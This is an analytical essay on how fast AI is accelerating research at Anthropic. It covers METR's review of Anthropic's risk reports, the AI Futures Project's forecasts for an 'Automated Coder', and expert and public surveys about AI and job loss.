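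Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that its models will improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the old pace. The second also requires that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of this doubling, and that progress would likely accelerate further if the trend continued.

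In August 2026 Anthropic published a second risk report, covering February to July. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR could compare this with a private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

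METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate as a summary of the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than two. But it would also have been accurate for an acceleration of 1.3, and readers could not have learned from it that the company thought it might already have reached two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani quote METR's overall judgement that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

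METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, and also called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

They could disagree partly because the answer depends on what one compares the new pace with. The policy mentions two comparisons, one with the fastest long period of progress before AI contributed much and one with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help. A figure near two on the first comparison can be well below two on the second. For example, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and, as METR guesses, AI caused 80% of the acceleration, then the other 20% of the 0.9 increase is 0.18, and progress without AI would have been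 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would have made progress 1.9/1.18 = 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Cotra, by contrast, concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had done so. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

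The November statement is therefore partly a forecast by people inside the company. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of the redactions. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the November statement, which concerns the pace of the whole company rather than a single model.

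A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would take precautions too late. But a threshold that depends on expectations is easier to raise or lower, particularly when outsiders can't see the forecasts.

### Reasons to report a high figure or a low one

AI company employees and their employers can have different interests in how much uplift is reported. Employees may report a high uplift because they own shares or are enthusiastic about AI, and they face no consequences if their estimate is wrong. But a high figure can create obligations for the company. If uplift reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, run more ambitious security research, test its models more systematically for hidden misbehaviour and report its findings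 for outside review.

The August report fits the theory that a company understates a figure that triggers duties, because the published wording about the number at which those duties begin was more reassuring than the private wording. But this is a single case, and the two versions differed mostly in how much uncertainty they expressed. Confidentiality may also explain some of the difference, since Anthropic says that details of its progress would help its rivals.

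Anthropic also had reasons to want a high number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing for investors as a plan based on AI that improves itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors who accept that plan would welcome news of an acceleration. So would people who want the whole industry to slow down, because fast progress strengthens their case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had urged such a slowdown in September.

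The November announcement is compatible with several of these motives. Anthropic accepted the duties, which a company intent on avoiding them would not have done. It also told investors that its research was speeding up, shortly before they could buy shares, and disclosed a risk that they might otherwise have complained of not knowing about. METR had finished its investigation on 29 October and published it on 5 November, so Anthropic may simply have been responding to outside scrutiny. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause was costly for a company that sells access to models, though its timing doesn't prove that the threshold prompted it.

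As in the 2022 forecasting tournament, some people with less at stake were too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic's estimate was closer to METR's figure, but it was an official estimate and much lower than the uplift that staff reported for themselves, so it doesn't show that the 12x figure was right.

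Insiders' official estimates may have come from the same internal data that METR later used. If so, the agreement between those estimates and METR's findings is not an independent check. A better check would need results that Anthropic doesn't supply, such as tests on unfamiliar tasks, graded by people who don't know which model they are grading.

### Beyond Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. METR's eleven-week assessment covered one company, and the 1.4 it obtained by including other developers' models describes benchmark scores. It doesn't show how fast those developers' staff work or how much of their progress comes from AI. A company with the same tools but more computing power could benefit from them to a different degree, because its researchers would spend less time waiting to run experiments.

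METR's early 2026 survey of a wider group of technical workers offers a rough comparison for the self-reports. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. Their estimate for March 2026 was 2x, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027. They expected a much slower rise than the one in Anthropic's staff estimates, but they were estimating value rather than speed, and they couldn't use Anthropic's best internal models.

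Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for comparing companies: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own results and plans to let several outside organisations monitor them. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported the same measures under the same definitions, readers could check whether staff at companies with similar levels of automation report similar uplifts. If one company's staff claimed far more uplift than staff elsewhere at a similar level of automation, there would be better reason to suspect that enthusiasm had inflated their estimates than Anthropic's answers alone can provide.

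## A model that dates the full automation of coding

Anthropic's staff surveys also supply figures for a forecast of when AI will fully automate coding, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, revises every few months. The group is known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and soon afterwards surpasses people at everything. The scenario's first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

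The group calls its milestone for coding the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company doesn't have to make that choice, and could still keep every engineer to decide what to build and check the results. The date is therefore a forecast of when coding will be automated, and you can't infer much from it about whether or when engineers will lose their jobs.

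Since August 2026 the group has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible and no government slowed it down. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for such delays, although some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Stating the condition makes the forecast clearer but harder to prove wrong, because the forecasters could blame a missed date on a slowdown.

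### Three routes to a date

The first version of the group's model extended the trend in METR's time horizons until AI reached the horizon that an Automated Coder would presumably need. But nobody knows what that horizon is, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, think it unclear whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will start to double more quickly, which can change the date a great deal. The measurements have also become less reliable, partly because, as Cotra notes, METR more often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take people.

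In August the group added two other ways to estimate the date. One extends the trend in coding uplift at AI companies until it reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. The other does the same with the annual revenue of the leading AI developer.

The revenue route assumes that customers pay more for AI that can do more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points AI has gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used at Anthropic. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much the leading company will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives.

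If the answer were twenty times today's revenue, for example, and revenue grew sixfold a year, the wait would be 20 months. The group's median guesses for current growth are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At the tenfold growth Anthropic has had for several years, the wait would be 16 months, and at 3.5-fold, roughly OpenAI's rate according to Todd, it would be 29. Anthropic's revenue may have grown partly because it took customers from OpenAI, and growth of that kind isn't evidence of how close AI is to automating coding. The group's formula also leaves out changes in profit margins and in how much computing power companies use to serve customers.

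Each forecaster decides how much weight to give each route, and the model combines the results. The forecasters give uplift the most weight because they are less uncertain about how much uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder than about what time horizon or revenue would.

All three routes led to similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the routes are less independent than they seem. The same people guessed the inputs for all three, and the time-horizon and revenue routes rely on the same forecast of how fast AI improves to turn a target into a date.

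### The uplift calculation

Lifland and colleagues also describe a simple version of the uplift route that gives similar results to the full model and needs only three inputs. These are the present uplift *P*, the uplift *T* that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the time *D* that the gain from AI takes to double. The gain is the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The wait is then:

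months = *D* × log₂((*T* − 1)/(*P* − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings of five months each, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The milestone arrives when a company would value AI above its engineers, which requires AI alone to be at least as productive as people alone. AI could make engineers much faster before then, but if it still couldn't do a few essential coding tasks, dismissing the people who do them would stop the work. Kokotajlo guesses that by the milestone, people and AI together would be coding twenty times as fast as people alone. The full model's median is 32 times, which would delay the milestone by less than four months.

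The present uplift is more controversial. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4x, while METR's follow-up trial found 1.04x for new recruits and 1.2x for returning developers. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower limit, since METR thought its own figures were too low. With the other two inputs unchanged, the formula gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
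|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The gain in the top row of the table is 75 times the gain in the bottom row, but the dates are only about two and a half years apart. Someone who thinks Anthropic's staff are badly mistaken about their speed can still expect an Automated Coder before the end of the decade if the gain keeps doubling every five months.

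The doubling time has a more direct effect, because the wait is proportional to it. Starting from 2x, a doubling time of three and a half months brings the milestone forward to November 2027, and a doubling time of eight months delays it to June 2029. If the gain stops doubling well before the uplift reaches 20x, the formula gives no date.

### What exaggeration does to the forecast

The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

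The group thought this was too fast to extrapolate. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend on the capabilities index, so the forecasters treated it as if it had appeared later, when the trend would have reached its score. This lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to his colleague Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both sensed that uplift was growing more slowly.

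Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift. They argue that this need not distort the measured doubling time, which is correct if staff exaggerate their gains by a constant factor. If employees always report three times their true gain, a true uplift of 1.25x appears in the survey as 1.75x, and a true 2x appears as 4x. The true gain quadruples from 0.25 to 1 and the reported gain quadruples from 0.75 to 3 over the same period, so both have the same doubling time.

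The exaggeration shifts the date because the forecaster starts from the wrong point. A forecaster who believes the 4x figure will predict an Automated Coder in 13 months instead of the correct 21. The error is always the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the exaggeration factor, which here is 5 × log₂ 3, or about eight months.

An exaggeration that grows over time distorts the forecast more. Suppose employees correctly report 1.25x in one survey, but ten months later they report 4x when the truth is 2x. The true gain has risen from 0.25 to 1, doubling every five months, while the reported gain has risen from 0.25 to 3 and seems to double every 2.8 months. A forecaster who trusts the surveys will have both the wrong starting point and the wrong doubling time, and will predict an Automated Coder in about seven months instead of 21.

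The exaggeration may well have grown, because people give AI more tasks that they would never have done by hand as it improves. METR expects such tasks to inflate answers about speed. The two surveys also used different averages, a median for the 1.25x and a geometric mean for the 4x. The 1.25x came from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, which may instead have made that figure too high and the growth too small.

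In the October Slack polls, staff reported an average uplift of 12x, up from 4x about six months earlier. The reported gain had therefore doubled every three to four months, faster than Kokotajlo had assumed. With a five-month doubling time, an uplift of 12x would put the Automated Coder only four months away, in about February 2027. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply an uplift of only 2.4x by late October. We can't tell from the polls whether AI was speeding up engineers much more than Kokotajlo thought or staff were exaggerating more than before.

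### From coding to research

A company with an Automated Coder still needs to decide which experiments are worth running, find computing power for them and train a new model that uses the results. The group therefore defines a separate milestone for AI research, the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches it when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

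Research taste is the ability to choose good experiments. Lifland's median guess is that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as a typical researcher's. AI's taste may be close to that of human experts. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks test a narrower skill than a research leader's judgement about which questions matter, and Anthropic itself rated Claude much worse than people at choosing goals.

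The main objection to expecting a rapid acceleration after the Automated Coder is that computing power would limit it. Even if coding were instant, experiments would take just as long to run. Hundreds of AI researchers would produce more ideas, but they would have to wait for the same chips. Todd calculates that making staff 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and cites an estimate by Anthropic that even a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace of progress.

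People who expect a rapid acceleration reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. If improved taste halved the number of runs needed for each discovery, the same chips would yield twice as many discoveries. Some of those discoveries would be ways to train AI with less computing power, which would free chips for more experiments. The better AI could then find the next improvement sooner. Researchers call the extreme version of this a software-only singularity, in which AI improves enormously without more chips.

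Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this loop would keep going for long. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave it a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not, and Erdil said this was probably their biggest disagreement.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed does not settle which of them is right. It shows that a shortage of chips has not yet prevented AI from speeding up research. But Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout, so METR did not observe what happens when AI improves while computing power stays fixed.

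Training takes time as well. If each new AI model needed three months of training, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however quickly its AI produced ideas. The group added this delay to its forecasting model in the summer of 2026, which made the predicted acceleration somewhat slower. Halstead suspects that the forecasting model still leaves out other delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he requires at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task.

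### Dates that moved both ways

The published dates are hard to compare because the group has changed the event it forecasts:

| Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| About the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
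| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* for the authors' median forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, and still have a median after 2029, because the remaining probability is spread over decades. In 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The group's model at the time gave December 2028, but Lifland had allowed extra time for mistakes in it.

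FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting organisation that helped write the timelines for *AI 2027*, was more cautious still. It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. The forecasters all considered the same milestone for the same project, so different wording can't explain this gap, though it can explain many of the gaps between surveys.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

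The group has also compared the scenario with events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, judging by measures such as benchmark scores. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they thought this figure was a worse guide.

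By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures the forecasters used and how they combined them. They had dropped some old predictions from the comparison and added newer data, so not all of the increase reflects faster progress. They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75%, or in early 2028 at a steady 60%.

Some of the scenario's other predictions did worse. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as far as the group knew, and the public paid less attention to AI than predicted, at least on the survey measure the authors had chosen. AI's effect on the speed of research also lagged well behind the other measures. This shortfall matters most for the forecast because faster research drives the scenario's later events.

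In November the group thought that this lagging measure had moved ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later.

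Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR reported occurring by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which used the most aggressive assumptions. That model combined the three routes, so their agreement in August had been poor grounds for confidence.

The forecasters then kept only the simulations that reached a 1.7x speed-up by November. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result relies on a small and unusual part of the original forecast, so errors in the model could affect it more than usual. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the date was later.

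METR's figure is uncertain, and its team would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 times instead of two. If AI accounted for 80% of that smaller increase, it would be making progress only about 1.24 times as fast, and there would be much less reason to change the August forecast. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors and did not reach a firm view of why the August model had gone wrong.

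Mowshowitz, who often agrees with the group, thought the update went somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% and argues that forecasters should have made much of the update months earlier, when AI companies were already describing their own acceleration.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

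The AI Futures Project campaigns for slower AI development, and an early date helps its case. It calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, in the opening paragraphs of its November update. Its members also have a reputation to protect, since they are best known for the scenario "AI 2027".

They don't seem to choose dates only to alarm people. In 2025, just after the scenario had brought them wide attention, they moved their medians to later dates, and when they graded the scenario, they found that events were moving more slowly than they had described. They also publish the model and their inputs, so anyone who distrusts a number can substitute their own.

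Still, a forecaster can arrive at an answer they like through many small choices. If Kokotajlo had chosen a present uplift of 2.5x and a doubling time of four months, the simple formula would have given 15 months instead of 21. With 1.7x and six months, it would have given 29 months. All these inputs are defensible, and a forecaster who leaned slightly towards early or late dates at each step would hardly notice it.

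The group concedes in its August update that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their inputs. They tried not to look at the results beforehand, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his own figures. The forecasters also rely on one another's impressions, as Kokotajlo did with Lifland's and Greenblatt's when he set the doubling time. If people in this small circle share an outlook, asking more of them won't remove the bias.

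The same caution applies to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. This shift is some evidence that the arguments persuade people who had resisted them. But Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped him research and write the essay, so it is not an independent check.

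In November 2026, Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo's 2028 date is for the Automated Coder, which need not be able to run a hospital or repair a roof. Erdil could therefore expect an Automated Coder in 2028 without changing his forecast for full automation.

Patel also asked them both about the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, a smaller disagreement than their median dates suggest. Erdil's two answers are compatible, since someone can give the event a 20% chance of happening before 2029 and expect a long wait if it doesn't.

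Erdil has had a large commercial stake in automation. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI, helped found Mechanize, a company that Patel introduced as "dedicated to automating all work". Dina (2026) reports in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Mechanize, which started with software, builds practice environments for coding agents, each with an instruction, a working codebase and a program that grades the result. The company said early in 2026 that investors had valued it at $500 million. Patel was one of the investors, so he had a financial interest in the company of one of the two people he was interviewing.

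In August 2026 Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion. The following month, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the talent acquisition. Erdil now works for Google DeepMind.

A financial stake in AI does not always lead people to predict early automation. When Erdil and Besiroglu launched Mechanize, they told Patel that AGI would take another three decades. This forecast is hard to dismiss as salesmanship, because they were asking investors to fund a company whose goal they thought was a generation away.

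A late date can suit such a company in other ways. Mechanize sells training environments, which are worth more if automation needs years of careful preparation than if AI will soon improve itself without outside help. An employee of an AI company also has a reason to doubt that a pause is urgent, and Erdil told Patel that it was too early to pause. But he held his view about slow progress before he joined Google, so the job can't have caused it.

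His dates have become earlier since then. Three decades from 2025 would be about 2055, although he may not mean the same thing by AGI and full automation. The change came during a year of rapid AI progress, as he moved to a company where he may see unreleased systems. His case therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from his new employer.

Erdil and Kokotajlo will learn something about whose forecast was closer before 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

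## Job-loss questions put to AI experts, economists and the public

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about dates, but both make a living from building or studying AI, unlike most of the people who may lose work to it. Several surveys have asked both groups the same questions about jobs. Those who benefit from AI are often calmer about its effect on employment, but this depends a good deal on the question asked.

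### Seventy occupations

The best-known estimate of jobs at risk comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American employment was at risk of automation within two decades. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes how they reached that figure. A small group of economists and machine-learning researchers met in Oxford and classified 70 occupations as at risk or not at risk, leaving out any they felt unsure about. They labelled 37 of the 70 as at risk. Frey and Osborne then trained a program on these labels and used it to classify 702 occupations.

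The accuracy figures Walsh quotes imply that the program identified 30 of the 37 occupations labelled at risk and wrongly added two of the other 33. It had therefore learned the group's opinions well, but this doesn't show that the opinions were right.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked much larger groups about the same 70 occupations in early 2017. The experts were 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news website. Walsh also asked everyone when computers would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

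| | Median number of occupations at risk | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 33 | 2061 |
| Readers | 37 | 2039 |

The readers' median of 37 occupations matched the number Frey and Osborne's group had chosen, possibly because the readers found the survey through an article that discussed Frey and Osborne's report. The matching numbers don't mean that the two groups chose the same occupations. Walsh's paper gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether AI researchers thought software and research jobs were safer than readers did.

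People who expected human-level AI later tended to rate fewer occupations as at risk. The experts were less worried about jobs than the readers and expected human-level AI later, which would make sense if they knew the technology's limits better. But AI researchers' forecasts have since moved closer to the readers'. In Grace's surveys, which used a stricter definition, the date by which researchers expected machines to be better at every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023.

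Other experts had been much less cautious, so the gap between experts and the public depended partly on which experts were asked. Walsh cites a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 people working on AI gave a median date of 2040, almost the same as the readers' date. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants are more likely to expect such intelligence soon.

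### Software engineers, truck drivers and jobs in general

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, made a larger comparison in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. The adults came from a panel recruited at random from home addresses. The experts had spoken at or written papers for one of 21 AI conferences, and only 12% of those on Pew's list completed the survey.

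Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, first in general and then for particular occupations. These are the shares who expected fewer:

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in general | 39% | 64% |
| Software engineers | 50% | 48% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |
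| Medical doctors | 18% | 28% |

The experts were far more optimistic than the public about jobs in general, but not about jobs for software engineers. Only 27% of experts and 24% of adults expected AI to create more software engineering jobs. Half of the experts expected fewer, although much of AI research consists of programming and pride in their own skills might have led them to think this work was safe. One expert told Pew's interviewers that they were excited about automating code even though it competed with their own job.

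Pew asked about ten occupations. On average across them, 45% of experts and 45% of the public expected fewer jobs. The public answered "not sure" more often than the experts did, and without those answers the averages are 48% for experts and 55% for the public. For jobs in general, the same adjustment gives 43% for experts and 77% for the public. The gap between the groups was therefore about seven points for the ten occupations and 34 points for jobs in general.

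The ten occupations are not a fair sample of the economy, and the public may have been thinking of others that AI threatens more. But the experts could also have believed that new work would make up for the losses, which is compatible with expecting far fewer truck drivers and software engineers. That belief is convenient for people who build AI, because they can accept nearly every specific prediction of harm without concluding that their work does harm overall.

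People outside the AI field also commonly expect others to bear the job losses. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 32% of American workers thought AI would reduce their own job opportunities in the long run. That is half the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, although the second figure includes people who don't work.

McClain and colleagues also compare experts at universities with experts at companies, who have more obvious financial interests. Of the company experts, 63% thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 55% of the university experts. Slightly more of them also expected to benefit personally (80% to 75%), but with only about 210 company experts, that difference could easily be chance. The two groups differed much more on trust, with 60% of university experts having little or no confidence in companies to develop and use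 AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. The report doesn't break down the answers about jobs this way, so it can't show whether working for a company made experts less worried about job loss.

The public's mood has hardly changed since. In August 2024, 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and in June 2026 the figure was 52% (Pew Research Center, 2026). AI systems improved greatly in between, so general concern about AI does not seem to follow its abilities closely, and people may be objecting to something else. In Robert Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, the public's main fears include losing basic human abilities and a technology that nobody can control. People with those fears may be more likely to believe that AI will also destroy jobs.

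*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October poll of more than 7,300 American adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs.

### How many people will still be working

Pew's question about "fewer jobs" doesn't specify how many fewer, so someone who expects AI to remove 1% of jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects it to remove half. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked for numbers instead. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

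The survey took about eight hours on average. The team paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best written explanations rather than for accuracy, and most of the forecasts can't be checked for years. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and the team adjusted the economists' results for experience and region.

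Its main measure of employment was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The better-known unemployment rate can miss people who stop looking for work. Suppose 62 of every 100 adults are in the labour force and three of them can't find a job. The unemployment rate is 3/62, or 4.8%. If seven of the people with jobs, about one in eight, lose them to AI and stop looking, the participation rate falls from 62% to 55%, but the unemployment rate rises only to 5.5%.

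Participation was about 62% when the survey ended. The respondents forecast it for 2030 and 2050, then forecast it again on the assumption that AI had progressed rapidly by the end of 2030. As in LEAP's rapid scenario, AI then surpasses every freelance software engineer, and most people at most other mental and physical tasks. These are the medians:

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, after rapid AI progress |
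|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 62% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62% | 60% | 57.7% |

Part of the expected decline comes from the ageing of the American population, so the difference between the last two columns better shows the effect each group expects from rapid AI progress. That difference is 2.3 points for the public, 3.3 for economists, 3.6 for superforecasters and 6 for AI experts. In Pew's survey, AI experts were less worried about jobs than the public was, but here they expected rapid AI progress to cause more than twice as much additional decline as the public did.

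The two surveys need not contradict each other, because people can expect fewer jobs while believing that the number lost will be small. Karger and colleagues also showed respondents a chart of past participation rates, which have usually changed slowly, and think that forecasters may have stayed too close to the historical figures. The AI experts in the two studies also differ. Nearly half of those in the later study work on policy, and many of them presumably study what could go wrong. With only about 50 AI experts, replacing a few volunteers could have moved the median.

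AI experts were also gloomier than economists about unemployment. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected a rate of 6% in 2050 and the median AI expert expected 8%. AI experts were also more pessimistic about business and analytical jobs, which are fairly similar to their own work. These jobs made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025. In the same rapid-progress scenario, economists expected that share to be about the same in 2050, while AI experts expected 18% and superforecasters 16%.

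By comparing economists' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid progress would leave about ten million fewer Americans in the labour force by 2050. But the average economist gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. Many also expected employers to adopt AI slowly, as they had electricity and personal computers.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

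Two economists' employment forecasts can differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about how capable AI would affect employment. Suppose two economists agree that 55% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 after rapid AI progress and 59% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts would be 58.6% and 57.4%, only 1.2 points apart.

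Now suppose two others both give rapid progress a 14% chance. One expects participation of 50% if it happens and 57% if it doesn't, and the other expects 60% and 62%. Their overall forecasts are about 56% and 61.7%, nearly six points apart, although they agree about the technology.

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mostly about what a given AI scenario would do to employment. They divided up the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. About 57% of it came from individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario. Another 40% came from disagreement about the effects of the same scenario, and only 0.2% from disagreement about how likely each scenario was. The finding contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier claim that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree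 about how fast AI will improve.

The division is less clean than it appears from those figures. Each scenario combines progress in coding, science and robotics, so two economists who accept "rapid progress" may be picturing different AI systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but judge from the written explanations that it had little effect.

The scenarios also describe AI only at the end of 2030. If one economist thinks AI will barely improve in the following twenty years and another expects it to transform the world again, the analysis would count this as a disagreement about the economy. The forecasts for 2030 avoid this problem, and they also show economists disagreeing far more about effects (12% of the variance) than about which scenario would occur (0.2%). Most of the variance in the 2030 forecasts was individual uncertainty.

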